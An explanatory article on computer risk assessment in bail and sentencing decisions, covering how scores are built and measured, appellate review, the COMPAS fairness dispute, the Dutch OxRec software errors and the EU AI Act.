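# Computer assistance in judges' bail and sentencing decisions: reliability, oversight and appellate review

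## How risk scores reach a judge and how appeal courts review the result

Courts in the United States and several other countries give judges a computer-produced assessment of the defendant before they decide whether to release an arrested person until trial or how to punish a convicted one. Most of these assessments come from a risk assessment instrument, a fixed procedure that uses facts about a person, such as age and criminal record, to estimate the chance of some future event. The resulting number or category is the person's risk score. A few systems recommend a sentence, and some judges now consult generative AI, software that writes text in response to a request.

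Risk assessment in US criminal justice dates back nearly a century, according to a December 2024 US Department of Justice report on AI in criminal justice. The report concluded that every state appears to use it somewhere in its system, although the underlying survey covered probation and parole, not courtrooms. For bail, Zottola, Massey, Desmarais and colleagues (2025) report in *Empirical Evidence* that at least half of the most populous jurisdictions use it.

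### The bail decision and the sentencing decision

A judge deciding bail considers what may happen before trial. Under the U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), the chapter that governs bail in federal courts, the judge must release the defendant on a promise to return (release on recognizance) or on a bond with no money down, unless that would leave too much doubt about whether the defendant will appear in court or would endanger somebody. In that case, the judge adds the least restrictive conditions that deal with the problem, such as a curfew or regular reporting to an agency, and orders detention only if no combination of conditions is enough. The judge takes into account the charge, the weight of the evidence, the defendant's history and ties to the community, and the danger that release would pose. The decision is not meant to punish, because the defendant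 has not been convicted. State rules vary, and many states let defendants obtain release by posting cash.

Risk scores suit this decision fairly well because bail instruments predict the outcomes at issue, missed court dates and new arrests. But the legal test is whether conditions could manage the risk, and a score does not estimate how much a given condition would lower it. That reduction can be considerable. In a meta-analysis of 12 studies that Zottola and colleagues summarise, people who received a reminder of their court date were about 35% less likely to miss it.

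At sentencing, the chance of reoffending is typically only one factor. The judge also considers how much punishment the crime deserves, whether the sentence will deter others, and what might help the person to reform, none of which a risk score measures. Few people would give a persistent shoplifter a longer sentence than someone who killed a spouse, even though the shoplifter may be far more likely to reoffend. A judge who departs from a score at sentencing has therefore not necessarily made a worse prediction, because the judge may agree with the score but consider another factor more important.

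### From a criminal record to a score

The designers of an instrument usually start with the records of past defendants whose later conduct they can trace. They look for facts that correlated with an outcome, such as a missed court date, and give each fact a weight, often a small whole number of points. To score a new defendant, an officer looks up the same facts and adds the points. Bail instruments have about ten items on average, according to Zottola and colleagues, and the makers of most of the widely used ones have published the items and the scoring rules.

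The word "AI" can mislead here, because most of the tools courts have are conventional statistical formulas. The Department of Justice follows an official definition of AI broad enough to include them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on these tools, gives several examples. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published bail instrument, uses nine factors. Its weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. COMPAS, a commercial instrument, has little documentation, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a weighted sum. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised, which many courts and probation services use, dates from the 1990s, and its designers based it on clinical psychology and criminology rather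 than machine learning.

Systems that learn complicated patterns from data are rare in this field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working example, at Pennsylvania's parole board, which used a random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees. Simulations have produced mixed results on whether such methods would predict crime better than older ones. One possible reason is that the few, simple inputs (age, past offences, pending charges, employment) may not contain many complicated patterns.

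Judges cannot readily use a raw point total, so the designers or the local court divide the range into bands such as low, medium and high. The "high" band might begin at a 20% chance of rearrest, or only at 45%, and perhaps the threshold should be lower for violent crime than for theft. Data cannot settle where to set it, because the answer depends on how one weighs a needless detention against a crime that detention would have prevented. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that two earlier choices, which outcome to predict and which measure of accuracy to use, are also value judgments.

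At the bail stage, a pretrial services agency typically prepares the risk score for the judge's file, often with a recommendation. That recommendation comes from a decision-making framework, a local table that converts scores into advice on release, bail or supervision. Two counties that use the same instrument but different tables can give opposite advice about the same defendant. At sentencing, the score is usually in the presentence report, a probation officer's account of the convicted person that the judge reads beforehand. When the judge's decision differs from what the instrument or its framework recommends, researchers call it a departure or an override.

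### What the accuracy figures mean

An invented example shows how the usual measures work and how much their results can differ for the same tool. Suppose courts release 1,000 people, and police later arrest 50 of them for a violent offence. The tool had put a "violence" flag on 200 of the 1,000, including 30 of the 50 who were later arrested.

| | Later arrest for violence | No such arrest | Total |
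|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The flag is informative, since flagged people were arrested for violence at six times the rate of the rest (15% against 2.5%). But 85% of flagged people had no such arrest, and a judge who detained everyone with a flag would have locked up 170 of these people to prevent the arrests of 30 others. The false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the instrument had labelled high risk, is 170 out of 950, or about 18%. The instrument also missed 20 of the 50 people who were arrested for violence.

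Accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, is a poor summary of these results. The flag was right about 810 of the 1,000 people (the 30 it correctly flagged and the 780 it correctly left unflagged), so it was 81% accurate. An instrument that never flagged anybody would have been right about 950 people, making it 95% accurate but useless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against simple accuracy for this reason.

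Most studies report the AUC (area under the curve) instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC needs no cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing instruments. The flag in the example has an AUC of about 0.71, which is ordinary for real instruments. A systematic review of six bail tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found values from 0.64 to 0.73, and a review of nine sentencing tools found 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. With smaller studies included, the sentencing range ran from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. When the outcome is rare, a flag can have an AUC in the low 0.70s, which researchers often describe as good, and still be wrong for 85% of the people who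 carry it.

Calibration, a different property, is the agreement between predicted and actual rates. If an instrument is well calibrated, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. The instrument in the example would be perfectly calibrated if the file stated "15%" for flagged people and "2.5%" for the others. If the file stated "60%" and "10%" instead, the ranking of people and therefore the AUC would stay the same, but the judge would see risks four times too high. Calibration matters most to someone reading a single person's score, but very few validation studies report it.

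Moving the cut-off changes the mix of errors without improving the instrument. Suppose a court lowers the cut-off so that the flag covers 400 people, including 40 of the 50. The flag now misses only 10, but the change adds 190 mistaken flags for 10 more correct ones, and the false positive rate rises from 18% to 38%.

All these figures have a weakness in that studies mostly measure crime by rearrest or reconviction. Victims reported only 41.5% of violent crimes and 31.8% of property crimes to the police in 2022, according to survey figures cited by the Department of Justice. How many of the unreported crimes police discover depends partly on where they spend their time. Data on missed court dates are better because the court itself records them.

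The other weakness is that nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released, which is called the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) illustrates it with a small-loans company that D'Amour once advised. When a loan officer approved a loan that the software would have refused, the company could check the repayment records to see who was right. When the officer refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. Courts have the same problem. Suppose that judges in the invented example had also detained 200 other people, 120 of whom the instrument would have released. If those 120 had been released, police might have arrested anywhere from none to all of them for violence, and the court could not narrow that range from its data without further assumptions.

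Some researchers fill the gap by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. This assumption fails if judges detained them for reasons missing from the record, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Where cases are assigned to judges at random, a better method is to use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate how similar people detained by strict judges would have behaved. This method still leaves out defendants whom no judge would release.

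### Predicting well, predicting better than judges, and improving decisions

Arguments about risk scores often conflate three questions that need separate evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish them: does the tool predict the outcome, does it predict better than judges do, and do judges decide better when they have it? A tool may predict fairly well but no better than an experienced judge. Or it may predict better than the judge and change nothing, because the judge ignores it. They borrow a comparison with drug trials, in which a compound has to pass early tests, then outperform existing treatment, and finally help patients under ordinary conditions.

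The two reviews agree that the tools have moderate predictive accuracy, but they differ in tone. Zottola and colleagues, writing for judges, report that scores "perform well", and one of them, Desmarais, led the review of bail tools that produced the range of 0.64 to 0.73. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read much the same literature and conclude that the evidence cannot establish which instruments are the most reliable, or how any of them would perform outside the place where it was tested. The more cautious reading tends to be supported by the practical advice in *Empirical Evidence* that a jurisdiction should validate an instrument on its own population before or shortly after adopting it, and revalidate it every five to ten years.

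It is harder to compare the instruments with human judgment. Zottola and colleagues rely on a 2024 meta-analysis of 31 studies, which found that instruments predicted violence and other offending better than people, including experts, did without one. This is substantial evidence about prediction as a task, but it does not show how instruments compare with judges deciding real cases. In many of the experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed, members of the public read a short, simplified description of a defendant and guessed whether that person would reoffend. Judges have much more information. Some of it is useful and not available to the instrument, and some, like a defendant's demeanour, may only distract them. Researchers also cannot simply infer a judge's prediction from the decision, especially at sentencing, where a long term may reflect the gravity of the crime rather than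 any prediction about the defendant.

The evidence is thinnest on whether scores improve judges' decisions, which is the question that matters most to a court thinking of buying a tool. A meta-analysis of 22 studies found lower odds of incarceration after courts and agencies adopted an instrument (an odds ratio of 0.63, where 1 means no change) and slightly lower odds of reoffending (0.85). However, more than half of the studies had serious design flaws, and the researchers rated the evidence as weak. Zottola and colleagues hold that decisions informed by scores lead to better outcomes, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effect so far is modest at most. The second judgment seems safer, because many of the favourable studies simply compare a court before and after a reform, when other things were changing too.

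Randomised trials avoid this difficulty. If judges receive scores in a randomly chosen set of cases, a difference in results between those cases and the rest is due to the score. D'Amour points out that such a trial can also measure exactly how much better or worse judges do with the score than without it, despite the selective labels problem. This holds provided that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision and that one case does not affect another. The trial gives only a range for how much better or worse the instrument would do alone.

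### How an appeal works

An appeal court reads the record of the bail or sentencing hearing (the transcript, filings and reports) and looks for error, rather than holding the hearing again. How closely it looks depends on the kind of error the appellant alleges.

Appeal courts generally defer to a judge's choice of sentence or bail terms. Under the abuse of discretion standard, they overturn that choice only if it was unreasonable or rested on a wrong legal or factual basis. One judge might give three years and another five on identical facts, and an appeal court could uphold both sentences. Appeal courts decide questions of law afresh, with no deference to the judge below. The way a defendant frames a complaint about a risk score therefore affects how much deference the judge receives. An appeal court would generally defer to the judge on a complaint that the score was given too much weight,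 but it would decide afresh whether the statute allows a judge to use a score for the purpose at issue.

Appeal courts do not defer to a judge who has abused their discretion, which can happen in several ways. A judge may rely on an improper factor, one the law excludes from the decision, such as race, or on inaccurate information, such as a score that counts another person's convictions. Where the law requires reasons, giving none can also be an abuse, since nobody can then check what the decision rested on. A judge who treats a recommendation as binding when the law leaves the choice to the judge has failed to exercise judgment. With risk scores, this last error is easy to allege but hard to prove, because a judge who follows the recommendation after real thought and one who follows it automatically may leave identical transcripts unless one of them explains the decision. Zottola and colleagues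 encourage judges to explain briefly when they override a recommendation, but an explanation is at least as valuable for an appeal when the judge has followed it.

The ordinary standards of review apply to a preserved objection, meaning one the defence raised in the trial court in time for the judge to deal with it. Otherwise, an appeal court may refuse to consider the point or may review it only for plain error. In US federal courts, plain error review requires the appellant to show a clear mistake that affected the outcome and would seriously harm the fairness or reputation of the courts if left uncorrected. Few appellants meet this test. The rule makes risk scores especially hard to challenge, because a lawyer who has seen only the words "high risk" in a report may not realise at the hearing that there is anything to object to.

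Even a preserved objection to a real mistake can fail, because appeal courts do not reverse a decision for a harmless error, meaning one that did not change the result. A judge who mentions the score but says the sentence would have been the same without it makes the sentence much harder to overturn on appeal, whatever was wrong with the score.

Bail decisions are hard to review in time because a defendant can no longer challenge pretrial detention once the trial is over. The U.S. Code therefore requires courts to rule promptly on these challenges. A defendant detained by a magistrate judge, a junior federal judge who handles many early hearings, can first ask the trial court to revoke or change the order, and can then appeal.

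### The right to a sentence based on accurate information

The rule against inaccurate information is backed by the constitutional right to due process. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Townsend v. Burke* (1948), is older than any risk assessment instrument now in use. Townsend, a Pennsylvania prisoner, had pleaded guilty to burglary and robbery without a lawyer. Before sentencing him to ten to twenty years, the judge read out his record and joked about a stolen saxophone. A magistrate had dismissed the saxophone charge, and Townsend had been found not guilty of two other charges the judge listed. Justice Jackson, writing for the majority, held that a sentence based on "materially untrue" assumptions about a defendant's criminal record violated due process, whether the errors were careless or deliberate.

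The opinion is narrower than that phrase suggests. The U.S. Supreme Court found the sentence unconstitutional because its factual basis was extensively false and the prisoner had no lawyer who could have corrected it. The severity of the sentence, which was within the legal limits, played no part in the result. Nor would every factual mistake violate the Constitution, since a judge may search diligently for the truth and still get something wrong. On causation, though, the Court favoured the prisoner, declining to assume that items the judge had emphasised so strongly had made no difference. Later courts have applied the principle in other cases, ordering resentencing where a judge relied on erroneous or unreliable facts or inferences, according to *Tooby's California Post-Conviction Relief for Immigrants*, a handbook for lawyers.

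In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because it rested at least in part on information that the defendant had no opportunity "to deny or explain". A jury had advised a life sentence for Gardner, who had killed his wife, but the trial judge imposed death, relying partly on a presentence report with a confidential section that defence counsel had not received. Florida argued that secrecy encourages people to speak frankly to investigators, and that judges can be trusted to use such material responsibly. Justice Stevens answered that confidences given under a promise of secrecy may be no better than gossip, and that courts often discover the truth through argument between opposing lawyers.

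The lead opinion in *Gardner* did not treat defense counsel's failure to request the missing pages as a waiver, partly because the state had not argued that it was one. It also rejected Florida's suggestion that the state's appeal court could fix the problem by reading the full report. The trial judge might have accepted the jury's advice after disclosure and argument, so the case had to go back to the trial level. The precedent is limited because Stevens wrote for only three justices, with a fourth agreeing on due process, and because the opinion relied heavily on the special character of the death penalty. The opinion also distinguished, but did not overrule, a 1949 decision that had let a judge use out-of-court information from a presentence report. The judge in that case had described the material in open court.

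The two cases are most useful for challenging risk scores based on incorrect inputs. If an officer enters a conviction that never happened and the judge relies on the resulting score, *Townsend* is a close precedent. A challenge is harder when the defendant's record is correct and the score is added up correctly. The defendant may then argue that the formula is unreliable for people in the same position, or that its owner keeps the weights secret and so leaves the defendant nothing to deny or explain. Eric Loomis took a complaint of this kind, about a COMPAS score, to the Wisconsin Supreme Court.

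## How accurate the scores are: COMPAS in Florida and OxRec in the Netherlands

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the instrument that Loomis challenged, and researchers have argued over its accuracy more than that of any other. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as Equivant.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS scores are based on 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest filled in by staff from criminal records. The questions cover education and whether the defendant has a job, among other things. In Broward County, Florida, where most people entering the jail filled in the questionnaire, each defendant awaiting trial received at least three scores, for the risk of a new offence, of a violent offence and of a missed court date. Scores run from 1 to 10 and are labelled low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high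 (8 to 10). Each score ranks the defendant against a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of the predicted event. Northpointe gave ProPublica an outline of its formula but kept the calculations secret.

### The Broward County study

ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported the results, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explained the method. The journalists kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records, and looked for a new arrest within two years. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing court. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

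The comparison of errors covers 7,214 people and treats any medium or high score as a flag. These are the figures for the two largest groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
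| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS missed | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. It had also failed to flag white defendants who did reoffend far more often than Black defendants who did. Even when the journalists counted only high scores as flags, Black defendants were still three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

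Overall, 61% of the people COMPAS flagged had a new arrest. About 45% of the whole sample did, so COMPAS was right 16 percentage points more often than flagging people at random would have been. Angwin and colleagues described its accuracy as somewhat better than a coin flip, but the 45% rate is the correct baseline. The violence score was much less useful to a judge looking at one person, since only 20% of the people it flagged had a violent arrest in the two years.

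ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had two full years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, estimated that this raised the rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest, whom ProPublica had selected properly. But the true share of flagged people who had a new arrest must have been lower than 61%. The main finding about race therefore still holds, but the tool looks somewhat worse at identifying future offenders.

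Northpointe's researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan rejected the charge of bias in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016). They replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, and that this was the proper test. ProPublica's own table supports the claim about rates, with new arrests for 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants. COMPAS also ranked people about equally well within each group, giving the higher score to the defendant who reoffended sooner in 62.3% of pairs of Black defendants and 62.5% of pairs of white defendants.

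### Why both sides could be right

The two sides were measuring different things, and arithmetic ties those things together. Four quantities matter. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that has the outcome, here a new arrest. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flagged. FPR is the false positive rate. In any group,

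FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The equation follows from counting. Suppose there are 1,000 people, the base rate is 50%, and PPV and TPR are both 0.6. Then 500 people have the outcome, and the tool flags 300 of them. Since 60% of all flags are correct, there are 500 flags in total, of which 200 are wrong. Those 200 are among the 500 people without the outcome, so the false positive rate is 40%.

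Now take another 1,000 people with a base rate of 30%, and suppose the tool still flags 60% of the people with the outcome and 60% of its flags are still correct. It correctly flags 180 of the 300 people with the outcome and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 without it, a false positive rate of only 17%. Although the tool is equally good by both measures in the two groups, people without the outcome are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the higher-rate group.

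Alexandra Chouldechova published this equation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), with COMPAS as the main example. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), which covers scores as well as yes-or-no flags. They considered three requirements: that a given score correspond to the same rate of reoffending in each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score across groups. No instrument can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. An instrument can come close to meeting all three only if one of those conditions is nearly true.

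The difference in rearrest rates alone would produce roughly three quarters of the Broward gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS had had the same PPV (61%) and TPR (63%) for both groups as it had in the whole sample, the equation would give false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%. The difference in TPR widened the gap, because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and only 52% of the white ones. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrowed it, but by less.

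Which measure a court should care about is still an open question. A judge reading one defendant's file needs a given score to mean the same risk for everybody, which is Northpointe's test. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has more reason to care about the false positive rate, since a high-risk flag can keep that person in jail for months.

Both measures can also mislead. If police in Broward had arrested another 500 white people for trivial offences, and all of them had scored low and not been rearrested, the white false positive rate would have dropped from 23% to 18% without any change in how COMPAS treated anyone else. Northpointe's test can be passed by a very crude tool. If a tool scored every resident of a neighbourhood at that neighbourhood's average rearrest rate, people with each score would be rearrested at the predicted rate, but careful and reckless residents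 would get the same score.

### What COMPAS adds to age and criminal record

ProPublica also used a statistical model to argue that COMPAS was biased. Among defendants with the same sex, age band, criminal record and outcome, it found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker disputed this argument in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They tried to rebuild part of COMPAS from the Florida data and concluded that the score does not fall in a straight line with age, although its maker had said it did. After they subtracted their estimate of the effect of age, the score did not necessarily depend on race.

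Their explanation is plausible. ProPublica's model put everyone aged 25 to 45 in one band, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones. If the score drops steeply within that band, ignoring the drop can make an effect of age look like an effect of race. But Rudin and her co-authors could only infer the formula from its results, so their claim about race is cautious. The company could settle the question by publishing the weights.

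Secrecy also makes errors in the inputs harder to correct. Rudin, Wang and Coker found people in the Florida data with long records and surprisingly low scores, possibly because of data-entry errors. They also discuss Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole and whose COMPAS form contained a wrong answer about his conduct in prison. Rodríguez found the mistake but could not show how much it had raised his score, because he did not have the weights. If each of the form's 137 entries had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about three forms in four would contain at least one error, though many of those errors would be harmless because each score uses only part of the form.

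The length of the form might be justified if it made predictions more accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether it does in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They showed people recruited online short descriptions of defendants, drawn from a sample of 1,000 in the Broward data, and asked who would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave sex, age, the current charge and past offences, but not race. Individual participants were right about 63% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 20 participants was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on the same defendants.

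Dressel and Farid then fitted a formula with two inputs, age and the number of past convictions. It also matched COMPAS's accuracy, at about 67% on the full data. Rudin and other colleagues had already developed a rule short enough to memorise, which uses only age, sex and past offences and performs about as well on the Florida data.

How well people compared with the algorithms depended on how the experiment was run. Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated it in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after every guess whether it was correct, whereas a judge who releases somebody may not learn the outcome for months, if ever. When Lin and colleagues withheld the feedback, people did considerably worse than the algorithms. The algorithms were also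 more accurate when both received a fuller list of risk factors, which the participants did not use as well.

Lin and colleagues therefore weaken the claim that untrained people predict as well as an instrument, though neither experiment tested judges. Their results don't affect the finding about the two-input formula, which may matter more to a court choosing a tool. On the Florida data, at least, that formula would have given a court about the same accuracy as COMPAS, and a defence lawyer could have checked it by hand.

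### What an ordinary accuracy figure leaves out

COMPAS is about as accurate as other risk assessment tools. When ProPublica used the full ten-point scale, the score ranked pairs of defendants correctly 66.4% of the time, a measure close to the AUC. Northpointe's own study had reported 68% and described values between 0.60 and 0.70 as low to moderate. Both results fall within the ranges that Desmarais and colleagues (2021) found for bail tools (0.64 to 0.73) and Fazel and colleagues (2022) found in the larger sentencing studies (0.57 to 0.75). An older review, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, pooled 68 studies from 13 countries and found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offences.

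Those averages may overstate the tools' accuracy. Desmarais and Jay Singh looked at 19 US tools in 2013 and found that most had only one or two American validation studies, often by the people who had designed the tool.

Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime because it misses undetected offences and includes some people who have done nothing. ProPublica searched the court records of only one county, so it would have counted a defendant rearrested in Miami, outside that county, as not reoffending. It also counted minor offences, such as driving with an expired licence. Including these can make a score look more accurate because it predicts arrests that few judges would jail anyone to prevent.

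The problem is more serious for comparisons between races. Suppose Black and white defendants committed new offences at the same rate but police caught Black offenders more often. The Black base rate in the table would then be too high. A score could pass Northpointe's test, because flagged defendants of both races were equally likely to be arrested, and still overstate how much crime Black defendants commit. Reanalysing arrest records cannot show how far this happened in Broward, because the records omit offences that did not lead to an arrest. This distortion probably affects violent offences less than drug offences, which police find largely by looking for them.

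Validation studies also rarely report calibration, partly for practical reasons. Calibration depends on the local base rate, so a tool that is well calibrated in one county may not be in the next. Measuring it requires a large number of people at each level of risk, and many tools give only points or a risk band, with no probability to check.

The omission matters in court because the label "high" overstated women's risk compared with men's, and a judge could not have known this from the label alone. In Broward, 61% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with a high score. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

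### OxRec: a validated formula and faulty software

In the Netherlands, probation officers advise prosecutors and judges on a defendant's circumstances, the risk of reoffending and the conditions that might reduce it. From 2018 they used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, for every advisory report. OxRec went wrong for years, even though it has a published formula, unlike COMPAS, and researchers had tested it on Dutch data and checked its calibration before the probation service adopted it.

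*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), examined OxRec's source code, the training material and how officers used the results. Researchers at Oxford built OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The Dutch version uses 13 facts about a person, including age, sex, violent convictions, employment, income, neighbourhood, and alcohol and drug misuse. Each adds to or subtracts from a total, which a formula converts into the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one and two years. For offences in general, a chance below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium, and above 50% as high.

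In the Dutch test, on 15,401 people, OxRec's AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. OxRec also greatly overestimated Dutch reoffending, so the developers scaled everybody's predicted risk down by the same factor. This matches the average prediction to the actual reoffending rate without changing the AUC. The weights still came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, though Dutch officers also scored people not yet convicted. In *Ewert v. Canada*, an Indigenous prisoner raised a comparable objection to tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people.

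The inspectorate found three faults in the probation service's software, all present since 2018:

- The programmers had swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people, which made the risk too high for people who had not been in detention and too low for people who had.
- The software counted people detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, this did no further damage.
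- The weight for drug problems in the formula for general reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the risk too low for people who had them.

The Dutch version also did not ask about two factors in the original tool, migration background and severe mental illness. The probation service had removed migration background to avoid direct discrimination. But the calculation still gave every person 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had been migrants. It also treated everybody as free of severe mental illness, so people with psychosis got scores that were too low. Filling gaps this way can work when researchers estimate the risk of a whole population, but the inspectorate held that for individual reports the probation service should have had the remaining weights recalculated.

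Of the 13 questions that stayed, 11 had a Dutch definition that differed from the one used to set the weights. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for children.

To estimate the effect of the errors, the inspectorate ran the correct and faulty calculations on every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. The faulty version never predicted exactly the right chance of reoffending. For general reoffending, it gave the wrong risk band in about 21% of combinations, too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%. For violent reoffending, it gave the wrong band in about 6%. Errors in the general score averaged around five or six percentage points, with some above 15.

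The 21% is a share of simulated answer combinations, not of defendants. The simulation gave every combination equal weight, however rare it is in practice. Probation officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, but the simulation cannot support an estimate that 21% of those uses, roughly 9,000 a year, were affected. The finding that most errors made the risk look too low needs the same caution. OxRec has four categories for time in detention, and three of them cover six months or more. If each category made up an equal share of the simulated cases, long detentions would be much more common there than among the people officers actually assess, many of whom may never have been detained. For people who had not been in detention, the swapped formula raised the score. The inspectorate gave no count of the people affected.

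It is also unknown whether the errors changed any sentence. The courts received the OxRec results, because each report stated the percentage and the band. The inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mentioned the results, but it did not study how judges weighed the reports. Officers could depart from the score if they gave reasons, and their final assessment agreed with it in 78% of cases. That figure alone does not show that they followed the score, because an officer's assessment and a formula based on the same criminal record will often agree.

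Other evidence suggests that the score did have some influence on officers. The software displayed it immediately before asking for the officer's own conclusion. A training podcast told officers that their unaided judgment was no more reliable than tossing a coin, even though that judgment was meant to be a check on an instrument with an AUC of 0.68. Of the five officers whom the inspectorate interviewed, some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment or could decide a doubtful case. The software also did not show officers which answers had produced a high score, although the formula was public.

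This matters to the argument about secrecy because publishing a formula lets outsiders test it but does not tell a defendant whether the court's computer uses it. Anyone with access to the software could have compared its weight for drug problems with the published one, yet no one reported the difference for seven years. The AUC of 0.68 describes a version of OxRec that Dutch probation officers had never used.

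The inspectorate also objected to two of the inputs, neighbourhood and income, as likely stand-ins for ethnicity. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, had made the same criticism of the neighbourhood score in 2020. The minister at the time answered that the score selected people by socio-economic status, not by origin. The probation service said the neighbourhood score changed a person's result by only 0 to 2% on average, and the inspectorate replied that an input with so little effect could hardly be necessary. Under the test used by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, such inputs are lawful only if they improve the predictions substantially and no reasonable alternative exists, but nobody had checked whether these inputs met those conditions.

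The inspectorate told the probation organisations of its first findings in July 2025, and they corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) announced in a letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, that the organisations would stop using OxRec from 12 February 2026. Officers would continue to estimate the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire, and colleagues would check their work. The organisations intend to bring OxRec back after a full check of the software and an investigation of the disputed inputs.

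The state secretary for justice expressed regret over the errors but said that nobody could establish whether they had changed any advice, let alone a court's decision, because the officers' judgment can't be reconstructed. That is probably true of many individual cases, but it is less convincing as a reason not to recalculate the scores. If the answers are still on file, recalculating would at least identify the people whose reports gave the wrong band.

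### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person. Tools that also use other evidence to estimate the risk of reoffending are lawful, but they are classed as high-risk and subject to strict rules. Systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case are also classed as high-risk.

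An old-fashioned formula can count as AI under the Act. The probation service had thought that OxRec did not, because it does not keep learning while in use. The inspectorate disagreed, because a statistical method had learned OxRec's weights from data. It concluded that three North American tools that Dutch officers use for sexual offences were not AI, because people had devised their scoring rules. On that reading, very different legal duties can apply to two instruments that look much the same to a judge.

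A tool can be classed as high-risk even if a human makes the decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, the classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system. A provider may claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as narrow procedural or preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people, as OxRec does. The officer's role does matter to whether a tool is banned outright. In the inspectorate's view, OxRec was not prohibited only because officers did not rely solely on the profile. On that reading, whether the ban applies depends on whether officers really form their own view.

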